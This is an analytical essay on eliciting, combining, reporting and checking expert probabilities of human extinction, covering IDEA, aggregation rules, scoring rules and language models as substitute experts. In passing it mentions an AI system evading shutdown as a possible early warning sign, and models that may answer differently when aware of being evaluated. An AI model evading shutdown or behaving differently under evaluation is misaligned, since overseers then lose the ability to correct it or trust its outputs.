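The first reading seems better supported for the step from "impossible" to "possible". Manheim asked for a reason, and the one dissenter was free to give one, which others can now examine. Public health measures have failed often enough that it is bold to claim they will always work. The second reading is harder to dismiss for the probabilities that followed, because accepting that something could happen is little help in judging whether its chance is 1% or 0.001%. A fairer interview would also have asked what might stop such a disease.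 Better still, a team could ask half the specialists that question first and the other half Manheim's question first, then compare their estimates.

### The Delphi method and the IDEA protocol

Manheim interviewed specialists himself, so his manner could affect their answers. Researchers have developed procedures that reduce the interviewer's influence and let experts learn from one another.

RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. A facilitator sends the same questions to each expert on a panel, and the experts reply separately with their reasons. The facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and anyone whose answer is far from the rest has to justify it. The experts then answer again. This continues for two or more rounds, ideally until the answers converge for good reasons.

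The IDEA protocol is a more recent variant that lets experts argue with one another and does not ask them to agree. Hemming and Burgman (2018), in *Who to Trust?*, set out its steps:

1. **Recruit.** The team invites a varied group, because a single well-qualified expert may be badly wrong.
2. **Investigate.** The experts clarify what the questions mean, study the evidence and write down private estimates.
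3. **Compare.** Each expert sees how their estimates differ from the others'.
4. **Discuss.** With a facilitator's help, they look for misunderstandings, question one another's evidence and consider why they might be wrong.
5. **Estimate.** Everyone gives a second, final estimate in private.
6. **Aggregate.** The team combines these by a mathematical rule, so nobody has to negotiate a group answer.

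For a quantity, such as the number of people who would survive a famine, the experts answer a question in four parts:

- What is the lowest plausible value?
- What is the highest?
- What is your best guess?
- How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

Experts who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it, so the limits come first. The last part matters because people are less overconfident when they choose their own level of confidence than when a team demands, say, a 90% range. The team then has to put the ranges on a common scale, usually 80%, by moving each limit:

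new limit = best guess + (old limit − best guess) × 80% ÷ stated confidence

Suppose an expert's best guess is 40, with limits of 20 and 100 and 60% confidence in that range. Adjusted to 80% confidence, the range widens to about 13 to 120. The experts see their adjusted ranges before the second round and can change them.

This adjustment works badly for tiny probabilities. If the best guess is 0.01%, the limits are 0.001% and 0.1%, and the confidence is 50%, the new lower limit is −0.004%. A team would have to raise it to zero, which erases the difference between very unlikely and impossible. Making the same adjustment on a logarithmic scale avoids this and gives a range of 0.00025% to 0.4%. IDEA normally omits the question about confidence for yes-or-no events, but the 2025 cybersecurity study included it for probabilities too.

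### What discussion corrects and what it can distort

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the protocol on 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef that monitoring programmes would soon answer. Seventy-six people in eight groups emailed first estimates, and 58 took part in the second round. Of the 44 who changed a best guess, 36 became more accurate overall. A typical group's 80% ranges contained the true value 69% of the time before the discussion and 77% afterwards.

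Some of the largest gains came from correcting simple mistakes. One participant had expected surveyors to find 60 crown-of-thorns starfish on each short tow across a reef, but during the discussion called this an error and changed it to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14. The study had no control group, so some people might have improved just as much if asked only to check their answers.

Questions about extinction can easily cause misunderstandings of this kind. One expert may count a few thousand survivors as extinction while another does not, and a short conversation can reveal the difference. Discussion can also bring out a fact that only one person knows. Most of the disagreement about extinction, however, is about the uncertainty that remains after that. The reef study cannot show that discussion improves judgement of this uncertainty, because its questions were about things that people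 measure regularly.

Beard and colleagues warn that some experts may adjust their answers to help the group reach a result. The Delphi rule that outliers must justify their answers draws out unusual knowledge, but it also gives outliers extra work that they can avoid by moving towards the middle. If nine experts put a scenario's probability at 0.01% and a tenth, who knows of a route the others have missed, puts it at 5%, the panel needs the tenth expert's reasons. If that expert moves to 0.02% instead of explaining, the summary will show a strong consensus and the panel will have lost the only estimate that accounted for that route.

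Anonymity helps keep peer pressure from distorting experts' scores. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used IDEA to choose emerging issues in biotechnology, and its organisers kept all scores anonymous and sought no consensus for this reason. But experts who answer in private still know what the others said, and may defer to the majority even without pressure.

Discussion can also polarise a group. Beard and colleagues describe how members may identify with opposing camps and move towards the most extreme views expressed. This seems a particular danger in discussions of AI, where some people's opinions about extinction have become part of their professional identity.

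The evidence suggests that stubbornness is at least as common as either effect. Hemming and colleagues saw little sign of groupthink in their reef study, where the typical participant changed only three of 13 best guesses. The tournament's participants barely converged either, although the Forecasting Research Institute had expected them to, according to Morris. Starting in teams with people like themselves might have hardened their views.

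The reef study supports holding a discussion, provided that the experts write down their estimates beforehand and give their final ones privately. A team should publish both rounds so that readers can tell whether the experts agreed before the discussion, which is better evidence than agreement reached only afterwards.

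## How many answers become one number

Once the experts have given their final estimates, the team has to combine them. Suppose five experts put the probability that a hazard will cause extinction by 2100 at 0.001%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 30%. The team could report 7.2%, 1% or 0.47%, depending on which of three common averages it uses.

### Mean, median and geometric mean

The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of experts. Here it is 7.2%. The mean makes most sense when the experts rely on incompatible theories. If exactly one of the five is right, and each is equally likely to be right, the chance of extinction is the mean of their answers. A high answer from one expert also raises the mean even if the other four disagree, which is useful to a government deciding on precautions.

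The drawback is that one extreme answer can determine the result. The 30% answer makes up 83% of the total, and without it the mean would be 1.5%. If the expert who gave it misread the question, most of the headline figure comes from that mistake.

A team that uses the mean should also convert the answers to the period it will report on before averaging them. Suppose one expert puts the risk at 1% a year and another at 0.01% a year. Averaging the yearly figures first gives a risk of 40% over a century. Converting each expert's figure first gives 63% and 1%, with a mean of 32%. If one of the two experts is right and the team doesn't know which, 32% is the correct figure.

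The median, or middle answer, is 1%. Beard and colleagues note that most surveys of existential risk report the median. A careless or dishonest answer can't move it far, since the expert who said 30% could have said 99% without changing it. But for the same reason, a well-informed minority may have no effect on it. If the experts who said 5% and 30% were the only two who knew of a new route to extinction, they could both have answered 90% and the median would still be 1%. Beard and colleagues also cite Alexey Turchin's objection that a median can be the wrong basis for precautions. Turchin argues that people preparing for advanced AI should concentrate on the earliest date it could arrive, rather than the median forecast.

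The geometric mean of odds needs a little more arithmetic. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 5% means odds of 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.053. The team multiplies the experts' odds together, takes the nth root for n experts, and converts the result back into a probability:

pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = pooled odds ÷ (1 + pooled odds)

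The five answers give pooled odds of about 1 to 213, or a probability of 0.47%.

The geometric mean is sensitive to differences between tiny probabilities. If the lowest answer were one in a million instead of one in 100,000, the arithmetic mean would still be 7.2%, but the geometric mean would fall from 0.47% to 0.30%. This sensitivity is useful if the expert has good grounds for the smaller figure, but it is a drawback if they just picked a number that felt small.

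The geometric mean also fits well with Bayes' rule. If new evidence doubles every expert's odds, the pooled odds double too, so the team gets the same result whether it combines the answers before or after the evidence arrives. The order does matter with the mean, which gives 13.5% if the team combines first and 11.6% if it combines afterwards. This advantage is smaller than it looks, because new evidence should also change how much the team trusts each expert.

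Satopää and colleagues (2014) found that the geometric mean of odds beat the mean and the median on 69 geopolitical questions answered by about 1,300 forecasters. However, geopolitical questions are a weak test of how well a rule works for probabilities close to zero.

*Utilities for Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023), a software package from the Forecasting Research Institute, offers further options. One is a type of trimmed mean, which leaves out some of the answers. The simplest version drops the highest and lowest of the five answers and gives 2.0%. Another is extremizing, which moves the pooled probability further from 50%. Raising the pooled odds in the example to the power of 1.5 cuts the estimate from 0.47% to 0.03%. The idea is that if several people have different evidence for the same conclusion, the group should be more confident than its average member. This argument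 is weak for extinction, because experts share much of their evidence and their errors are correlated.

### Zeros and blank answers

Now suppose that the expert with the lowest estimate writes 0%, or leaves the question blank and the team omits the answer.

| Rule | Lowest answer is 0.001% | Lowest answer is 0% | Lowest answer omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.2% | 7.2% | 9.0% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 3% |
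| Geometric mean of odds | 0.47% | 0% | 2.1% |

An answer of zero barely changes the mean or the median, but it makes the geometric mean zero, because the geometric mean multiplies the answers together. One expert can therefore override everyone else's answers. An answer of 100% is just as disruptive to a geometric mean of odds, because its odds are infinite.

According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, answers to the 2023 survey of AI researchers ranged from 0% to 100%. Nobody can calculate a geometric mean of odds from those answers without changing or removing some of them.

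A team can replace each zero with a small positive number, but the result then depends on which number it chooses. In the example, replacing the zero with 0.01% gives a geometric mean of 0.74%, and replacing it with one in a billion gives 0.07%. If possible, the team should ask the expert whether zero meant "impossible" or "too small to bother with".

Blank answers affect all three rules. Leaving them out amounts to assuming that the people who skipped the question would have answered much like everyone else. If the fifth expert left the question blank because extinction seemed impossible, leaving out the blank instead of counting it as 0% raises the median from 1% to 3%. A questionnaire can reduce this problem by offering "no opinion" as a separate choice from 0%, and the team can report how many people chose it.

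### Cooke's method

Roger Cooke's Classical Model gives more weight to experts who do better on test questions. Colson and Cooke (2017) explain in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that experts answer calibration questions from their own field alongside the questions the team cares about. The team already knows the true answers to the calibration questions or will learn them later. Experts give ranges as well as best guesses, and each expert gets two scores.

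Statistical accuracy measures how well the expert's ranges match the true values. It is roughly the probability that someone whose ranges were perfectly reliable would do at least as badly by chance. If an expert gives ten ranges with 90% confidence and two miss the true value, that probability is about 26%. If seven miss, it is about 1 in 110,000. Information measures how narrow the ranges are, so an expert can't score well just by giving very wide ranges.

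An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their statistical accuracy and information scores, but anyone whose statistical accuracy is below a cutoff gets no weight. Here are some invented scores for the five experts, with a cutoff of 0.01.

| Answer | Statistical accuracy | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.0002 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.6 | 1.0 | 60% |
| 1% | 0.2 | 1.5 | 30% |
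| 5% | 0.05 | 2.0 | 10% |
| 30% | 0.001 | 2.5 | 0 |

The weighted mean is 0.86%, far below the ordinary mean of 7.2%. If the experts who said 0.1% and 5% had swapped scores, the weighted mean would have been 3.3%.

The case for weighting is that experts differ greatly in how well they judge their own uncertainty. In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. The best expert's accuracy score in a study was typically hundreds of thousands of times the worst expert's. One or two people can therefore receive most of the weight, which loses much of the benefit of having a panel.

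Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, tested the method on 49 studies with 530 experts. They set the weights using about 80% of each study's calibration questions and tested them on the rest. The weighted combination scored better overall than an equally weighted one in 42 of the 49 studies. Its advantage came from narrower ranges, since its average statistical accuracy was slightly worse (0.43 against 0.54).

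Beard and colleagues doubt that the method suits existential risk, because nobody can test experts on unprecedented events. No study they reviewed had used it for this purpose.

Cooke and colleagues also warn against combining experts' ranges by averaging their endpoints. If one expert is 90% sure a value lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure it lies between 10 and 11, averaging the endpoints gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. It is better to average the probabilities the experts give to each possible value, which gives a range from 0 to 11.

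Combining experts' full distributions can also improve the central estimate. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true answer was 200. The average of the experts' middle estimates was 533, while the median of their combined distributions was close to 200.

### Reporting the spread

A single figure doesn't show how much the experts disagreed. The panel in the example has a median of 1%, but its highest answer is 30,000 times its lowest. A panel whose five answers all lay between 0.8% and 1.2% could have the same median. A policymaker might treat 1% as a settled estimate if the experts largely agreed, but look for the cause of the disagreement if they didn't.

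The survey of AI researchers shows how a wide spread of answers can raise the mean. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* asked 241 models the same question, and the middle 90% of their answers ran only from 3.5% to 15.8%. The models had the higher median, but the researchers had the higher mean (16.2% against 10.2%) because some researchers gave very high estimates.

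A team with a small panel can list every answer, and a team with a large panel can give several percentiles and publish the data. A range such as "0.001% to 30%" is less useful by itself because it reflects only the lowest and highest answers.

### The Oxford survey of 2008

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) reported medians in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* but also plotted the individual answers as dots. The informal survey, held at the 2008 Oxford conference, covered disasters before 2100.

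| Cause | Median for at least 1 billion deaths | Median for extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 1% | 0.5% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 5% | 0.05% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 1% | 0.03% |
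| Any cause | Not asked | 19% |

For AI, the medians for a billion deaths and for extinction are the same, which suggests that respondents expected an AI that killed a billion people to go on to kill everyone. For nuclear war, the median for extinction is a tenth of the median for a billion deaths.

Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They omitted blank answers, although they recognised that some people might have meant them as zero. If many did, the medians are too high. The effect could also differ between causes, since someone who thought nanotechnology weapons were a fantasy might have skipped that question but answered the one about nuclear war.

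It is tempting to use the 19% to work out how much risk the respondents saw in causes that were not on the list. Nuclear war has to come out first because it falls within "all wars". If the other seven causes are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes extinction is

1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.995 × 0.9995 × 0.9997) ≈ 15.6%

That leaves a gap of 3.4 percentage points. The gap doesn't measure the risk from unlisted causes, because medians don't add up the way one person's probabilities do. Suppose three respondents each give 10% to a different cause and 0% to the other two. The median for every cause is 0%, but all three respondents put the total risk at 10%. The gap is then 10 percentage points, even though no respondent saw any risk outside the list. Other patterns of answers can make the gap negative.

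The categories also overlap. If nanotechnology weapons or an engineered virus killed everyone in a war, the calculation would count that event twice. Removing the double counting would lower the 15.6% and widen the gap. Each median may also come from a different set of people, depending on who left which questions blank.

The respondents' own suggestions are better evidence of what the list missed. Several proposed a totalitarian world government, disasters caused by climate change, ecological or resource crises, and "other risks", including unknowable ones. Further suggestions were:

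- asteroid and comet impacts
- physics research
- electromagnetic pulses
- genocide and other mass killing by governments
- contamination brought back by space probes
- high-tech attacks on societies that depend on fragile computer systems
- bad crisis management
- declining quality assurance.

Sandberg and Bostrom gave no probabilities for any of these. A ranking of extinction risks based only on the survey's figures would therefore leave out climate change and asteroids, although respondents raised both.

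### From "insufficient evidence to rule out" to a headline

A team can also summarise its experts' answers in words, but this loses even more information than averaging them. "Extinction cannot be ruled out" would fairly describe the five answers in the example, but it would also fairly describe five answers of 0.001% or five answers of 30%.

The UK Government Office for Science's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, published in October 2023 before an international summit on AI safety, drew on more than 50 experts. Its summary reports "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future AI could pose an existential threat if misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled, but adds that many experts see this as "highly unlikely". These statements are compatible because experts can believe a threat is highly unlikely without having enough evidence to rule it out.

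News outlets mostly put the first statement in their headlines:

- The Journal's *Insufficient evidence to rule out threat to humanity from AI* (2023) stays close to the original wording, and its second sentence mentions the "very low likelihood".
- City AM's *No10* attributes the statement to the prime minister's office, with the headline "We can't rule out AI posing 'existential threat' to humanity". Its article says the technology could "wipe out the human race", and mentions that experts consider the threat "highly unlikely" only in the fourth paragraph. The original document is marked as not being a statement of government policy, which City AM acknowledges further down.
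- Banbury FM's *Sunak to address benefits and possible existential threat in speech on AI* (2023) reports that the paper "warns of a possible existential threat".

None of these is exactly false, but a lack of evidence has gradually become a warning. The equally accurate headline "Many experts think AI is highly unlikely to threaten humanity's existence" would have given readers nearly the opposite impression. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, came closer to conveying both statements when he said that humanity could lose control of AI "in the most unlikely but extreme cases", as quoted in LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority*.

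Research on language suggests that "possible" and "could" can mislead readers about extinction risks. Juanchich et al. describe an "extremity effect", in which people completing a sentence about what is possible tend to choose the most extreme outcome available. But Teigen and Filkukova (2013) found in *Can > Will* that people also believe such outcomes are probable. A scientist may therefore describe the worst case by writing that a hazard "can" cause extinction, and a reader may take this as a forecast.

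Official definitions help only readers who know them. Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* reports a quiz in which more than 5,000 people put numbers on common phrases. Their answers varied most for "realistic possibility", which officially means a 40% to 50% chance in the UK.

Beard and colleagues recommend following the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which rates probability and confidence separately. "Likely" describes the chance of an outcome, while a level of confidence describes how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. In those terms, the UK document's summary might have read "very unlikely, in the view of many experts, but with low confidence", and a journalist would have had to cut the sentence to report only the alarming part.

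## Whether the resulting estimates can be checked

Readers can learn from a label such as "low confidence" that an estimate may be wrong, but not by how much. Forecasters usually measure their error by waiting to see what happens. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If people are still alive in 2100, their survival will be weak evidence about who was right, and it will come too late to inform decisions made this century. In the 2022 tournament, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts. Survival is therefore 99% likely if the superforecasters are right and 94% likely if the experts are, so observing it would shift the odds towards the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.05.

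### How long a record would have to be

A team could instead judge forecasters by their record on other rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives a probability of 0.1% to every event in a series of independent events, another gives 1% to each, and none of the events happens.

| Events in the series | Chance of no events if 0.1% is right | Chance of no events if 1% is right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
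| 10 | 99.0% | 90.4% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 36.6% | 2.5 |
| 300 | 74.1% | 4.9% | 15 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 0.004% | 8,500 |

If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 0.1%, ten results without the event barely distinguish them. It takes about 330 such results to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1, which would take 33,000 years for a risk stated per century. A single event can also reverse which forecaster is favoured. A series of 100 results with no events favours the 0.1% forecaster by 2.5 to 1, but one event in the series would favour the 1% forecaster by about 4 to 1.

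Seismologists have the same difficulty, even though they can check their forecasts against earthquakes that have happened. In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) compared a forecast of 0.1% with one of 0.033% over 10,000 trials. Standard scores clearly favoured the higher forecast only if more than 12 events occurred, and the lower one only if fewer than two did. If 0.1% were exactly right, ten events would occur on average, and the chance of more than 12 would be about 21%, so even 10,000 trials would probably not show clearly which forecast was better.

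The choice of score matters too. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. When a rare event doesn't happen, a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001 and a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001. Forecasting 61% instead of 60% for an ordinary event that then happens lowers the score by 0.0079, about 80 times the difference between those two scores. In a record that mixes elections with rare disasters, small differences on the elections would decide how forecasters rank.

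The Brier score can also rank a forecast of zero above a more sensible one. In an example from *The problem with the Brier score*, an event has a true probability of one in ten, and a forecast of zero gets a better average score than a forecast of one in four. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so its penalty for false certainty has no limit. Serafini and colleagues suggest it may suit warning systems, where overconfidence can lead to deaths. Both scores are "proper", meaning that the true probability gets the best score on average, but they can rank two wrong forecasts differently.

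Counting correct answers is even less useful. Someone who always predicts that a one-in-a-thousand event won't happen will be right 99.9% of the time. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) shows that as events become rarer, many common measures stop reflecting skill at detecting them, and it proposes measures that still do. But even these can't be used to check extinction forecasts, because they require some of the predicted events to have occurred.

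### The tournament's first scored questions

The nearest available test is how well the same people forecast questions that have since been settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports on 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of the 38 are about AI benchmarks. One was about a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The other three were about scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

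| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

AI progress surprised both groups, but surprised the superforecasters more. Taken alone, each of the four results favours the experts by a factor of two to four. The results are not independent, since unexpectedly fast progress in language models probably explains most of them. They are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to four, and multiplying the factors, which gives about 65, would overstate the experts' advantage.

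Experts forecast climate technology less accurately than superforecasters did. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. Specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but their forecasts were closer to the outcome only for AI.

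Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A sample of the educated public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. However, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. For extinction, the no-change rule would predict survival every year and be correct until extinction occurred.

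The correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks, including extinction, were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. These results therefore do not support the claim that the better forecasters sided with either the sceptics or the people who were worried.

This is a weak test, since it uses fewer than a quarter of the questions and many of those were about quantities that change slowly. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's original announcement pointed out that some forecasters with outstanding records elsewhere, including the group Samotsvety, give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, but admitted that this sample was tiny and hand-picked. More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general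 intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

### Rewarding people for predicting one another

If nobody can check a forecast against the outcome in time, an organiser can compare it with other forecasts. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) recruit people with strong forecasting records, divide them into two teams and ask each person to predict the other team's median. They give larger prizes for closer predictions.

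The hope is that people who expect the other team to research a question carefully will do best by researching it carefully themselves. In the paper's model, each forecaster tries to maximise

−α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − cost of effort

where f is the person's forecast, θ is the truth and f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts. α is how much the person cares about being right, and π is the size of the prize. The organiser can't observe θ but can raise π, which makes extra research worthwhile.

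The model assumes that each person's information is centred on the truth. If everyone shares the same mistake, their forecasts cluster around it and nobody loses any of the prize. For example, if both teams overlooked a route to extinction and answered 0.01% when the real risk was 1%, every member would still get a perfect score.

Forecasters can reach the same agreement through laziness. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all answer zero without thinking, all answer 100 million after a quick search, or all answer 500 million after serious modelling. In each case they agree, so none gains by being the only one to change their answer. The first two outcomes disappear if everyone knows that at least one of the three always does the work, provided they expect careful research to lead to the same answer.

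Rare knowledge is a harder problem, because someone who has read an obscure but important article has a financial reason to leave it out of the forecast if the other team probably hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. But if each has a 1% chance, as might be the case for an unfamiliar biological hazard, the chance that all of them miss it is 61%.

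The method did well in an experiment on short-term questions. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another could win prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third had no reward for doing well. The two rewarded groups' main forecasts were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third group's. On a second measure, which also covered the ranges people gave, the group rewarded for matching the panel did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy.

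This shows that rewarding people for agreeing with a panel can make them try harder when the panel has a good record, but not that any panel's estimates of extinction risk are worth matching. Dropping that reward isn't clearly better. Seismologists have used a betting score that depends on competing forecasts, and Serafini and colleagues prove that with three or more forecasters it favours those who differ from the average, even over a forecaster who has the probability exactly right.

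Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that tournament participants strongly worried about AI overestimated other participants' long-range estimates of AI risk. Their own forecasts were unusually extreme for the long range but not for the short range. The paper suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of being embarrassed by the outcome. That is plausible, but people who find an argument convincing may also expect it to convince others. Misjudging other participants' opinions doesn't show that they misjudged AI risk itself.

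### Early signs

A team can also link extinction to something that people will observe sooner, such as an AI system evading shutdown. For any early sign,

P(extinction) = P(extinction if the sign appears) × P(sign) + P(extinction if it doesn't) × P(no sign)

Suppose two forecasters both give a certain sign a 20% chance of appearing by 2030.

| | Extinction, overall | Extinction if the sign appears | Extinction if it doesn't |
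|---|---|---|---|
| Worried forecaster | 5% | 15% | 2.5% |
| Sceptic | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.05% |

If the sign appears, each forecaster should triple their estimate. A sceptic who stayed at 0.1% would contradict their own earlier reasoning, so the method exposes inconsistency. But the estimates would still differ by a factor of 50, and the sign's appearance would not support either forecaster over the other, because both gave it the same chance. If the sceptic had given it only a 2% chance, its appearance would favour the worried forecaster by ten to one. Even then, it would test their expectations about the sign, not the claimed connection between the sign and extinction.

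McCaslin and colleagues used their interviews with AI specialists to develop more useful forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then judged how much the answer to each question would change their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. On average, the questions due to be settled in 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. That is a large improvement, but the measure reflects only how much the answers would change these eight people's estimates.

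Conditional forecasts can also mislead people who use them to choose policies. Karger and colleagues give the example of a mask mandate. A forecaster who believes that masks save lives may still expect more deaths in a year with a mandate than in a year without one, because governments impose mandates when an outbreak is bad. Similarly, an expert might give a higher chance of extinction in a world with a strict AI treaty, since frightening events would make a treaty more likely. Karger and colleagues recommend asking what would happen if a government adopted the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged.

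### Language models in place of experts

All these checks take a lot of expert time. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop where 22 specialists discussed whether language models could supply some of the judgements. People who know both a hazard and recent AI well are rare, and interviewing them is slow and expensive. A team can ask a language model thousands of questions and repeat an entire study when new evidence appears.

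The paper cites research in which language models gave informative starting estimates but were biased towards well-represented contexts, and different models gave inconsistent answers. This bias is a problem for a study of extinction, because published text is likely to cover nuclear winter more fully than a hazard that a few biologists have only recently discussed. A model trained on that text would tend to repeat the gaps in the literature.

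Without a known answer, researchers also can't tell whether a model's estimate is right. Jackson and colleagues describe simulated experts whose estimates of cybersecurity risks were coherent and moved in plausible directions, but nobody had shown that the estimates were accurate. Close agreement with human experts would not show this either, because human experts disagree with one another and may be wrong too.

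Using language models to estimate risks from AI poses a further problem, because the models are built in much the same way as the systems under study. Jackson and colleagues warn that models' answers may become biased as the models become more capable and more aware of being evaluated. Jackson and colleagues want people to oversee the process and researchers to use other methods alongside it. For now, language models seem better suited to suggesting scenarios for people to examine than to providing the final probability.

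### Whether to publish a probability at all

Some critics think these problems make the estimates not worth reporting. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) responds to a senior researcher at the AI company Anthropic who had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Shendruk calls such a figure "a hunch with a percent sign". Rain forecasts are based on physics and long records, and estimates of the risk of flying on a century of accidents, but nothing comparable exists for extinction. On this view, averaging many experts' opinions only produces another baseless number, and expressing it as a percentage makes it seem more reliable than it is.

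Some people who give estimates partly agree. Axios reports that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton put the chance at 10% to 20% but said that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". RAND's team doubted that such probabilities were much use to policymakers, but its position was milder than Shendruk's.

Shendruk is right that no record of extinctions supports the figures, and that a speaker's reputation often makes them sound more certain than they are. But the article's claim that studies show experts' guesses are no better than anyone else's is too strong. The tournament's participants easily beat the educated public on short-run questions, and taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. These results show that some people judge an uncertain future better than others, though not that the participants' extinction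 estimates are accurate.

The main reply to the critics is that governments have to compare risks anyway. A government that spends more on pandemics than on asteroids has judged their relative importance, whether or not it writes down a probability. Replacing numbers with words may also lose information. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum quotes the psychologist Barbara Mellers, whose research on geopolitical forecasts found that verbal phrases and coarse scales made the forecasts less accurate. Mellers's co-author Jeffrey Friedman said the benefit of precise numbers was especially large for very rare events, such as mass atrocities. But atrocities, unlike human extinction, do occur, so researchers can score forecasts of them. The finding is a good reason to let experts give precise answers, but only weak evidence that precise estimates of extinction risk are meaningful.

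Sometimes a rough estimate is enough. Suppose a programme costs $10 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk from some hazard, and a government is willing to spend $5 million to save a life. With 8.2 billion people alive, the programme is worth its cost if the chance of extinction from that hazard is above about 1 in 410,000:

$10 billion ÷ (0.1 × 8.2 billion × $5 million) ≈ 0.0000024

An expert who says 0.1% and one who says 1% disagree by a factor of ten, but both would support the programme. The calculation even leaves out deaths from disasters that don't cause extinction.

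Choosing between programmes is harder. Jackson and colleagues argue that two risk models can give very different totals and still be useful if they rank the measures in the same order. Extinction estimates often won't agree on the order, since Toby Ord and the tournament's superforecasters ranked engineered pandemics and nuclear war in opposite orders. A government choosing which of the two risks to address would have to examine the reasons for the estimates.

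Refusing to publish any figures would hide that disagreement without removing it. But a percentage is hard to defend when the person giving it doesn't say what it covers or how they arrived at it.

### What a study can publish besides its estimate

A team can make the weak points in its estimate easier to find, though it can't prove the estimate right. The best-supported way is to repeat the analysis with a different panel or a different screen. The tournament did this in effect by reporting superforecasters and experts separately. Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing several models for the same reason, as researchers do for climate and epidemics. Weather forecasters can also give more weight to models that have predicted better, but nobody can do that for extinction.

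A second team can also help estimate how many scenarios both teams missed. If one team lists 20 scenarios, another lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10, or 30. The two lists contain 25 different scenarios, so about five are missing. Ecologists use a similar method to count animals. If the teams read the same literature, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. The method also estimates only the number of scenarios, not their probability, and it can't count dangers that nobody can imagine.

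A team has to ask its panel for the probability of everything left off the list, and the experiments with car faults suggest that the panel's estimate will be too low. Nobody seems to have tested a correction for extinction estimates, but a team could at least show how much the error would affect the total. If named scenarios add up to 3% and the panel gives 1% to all others, the total is about 4%. If the true figure for the others is three times as high, the total is about 6%, so this error alone wouldn't change the order of magnitude.

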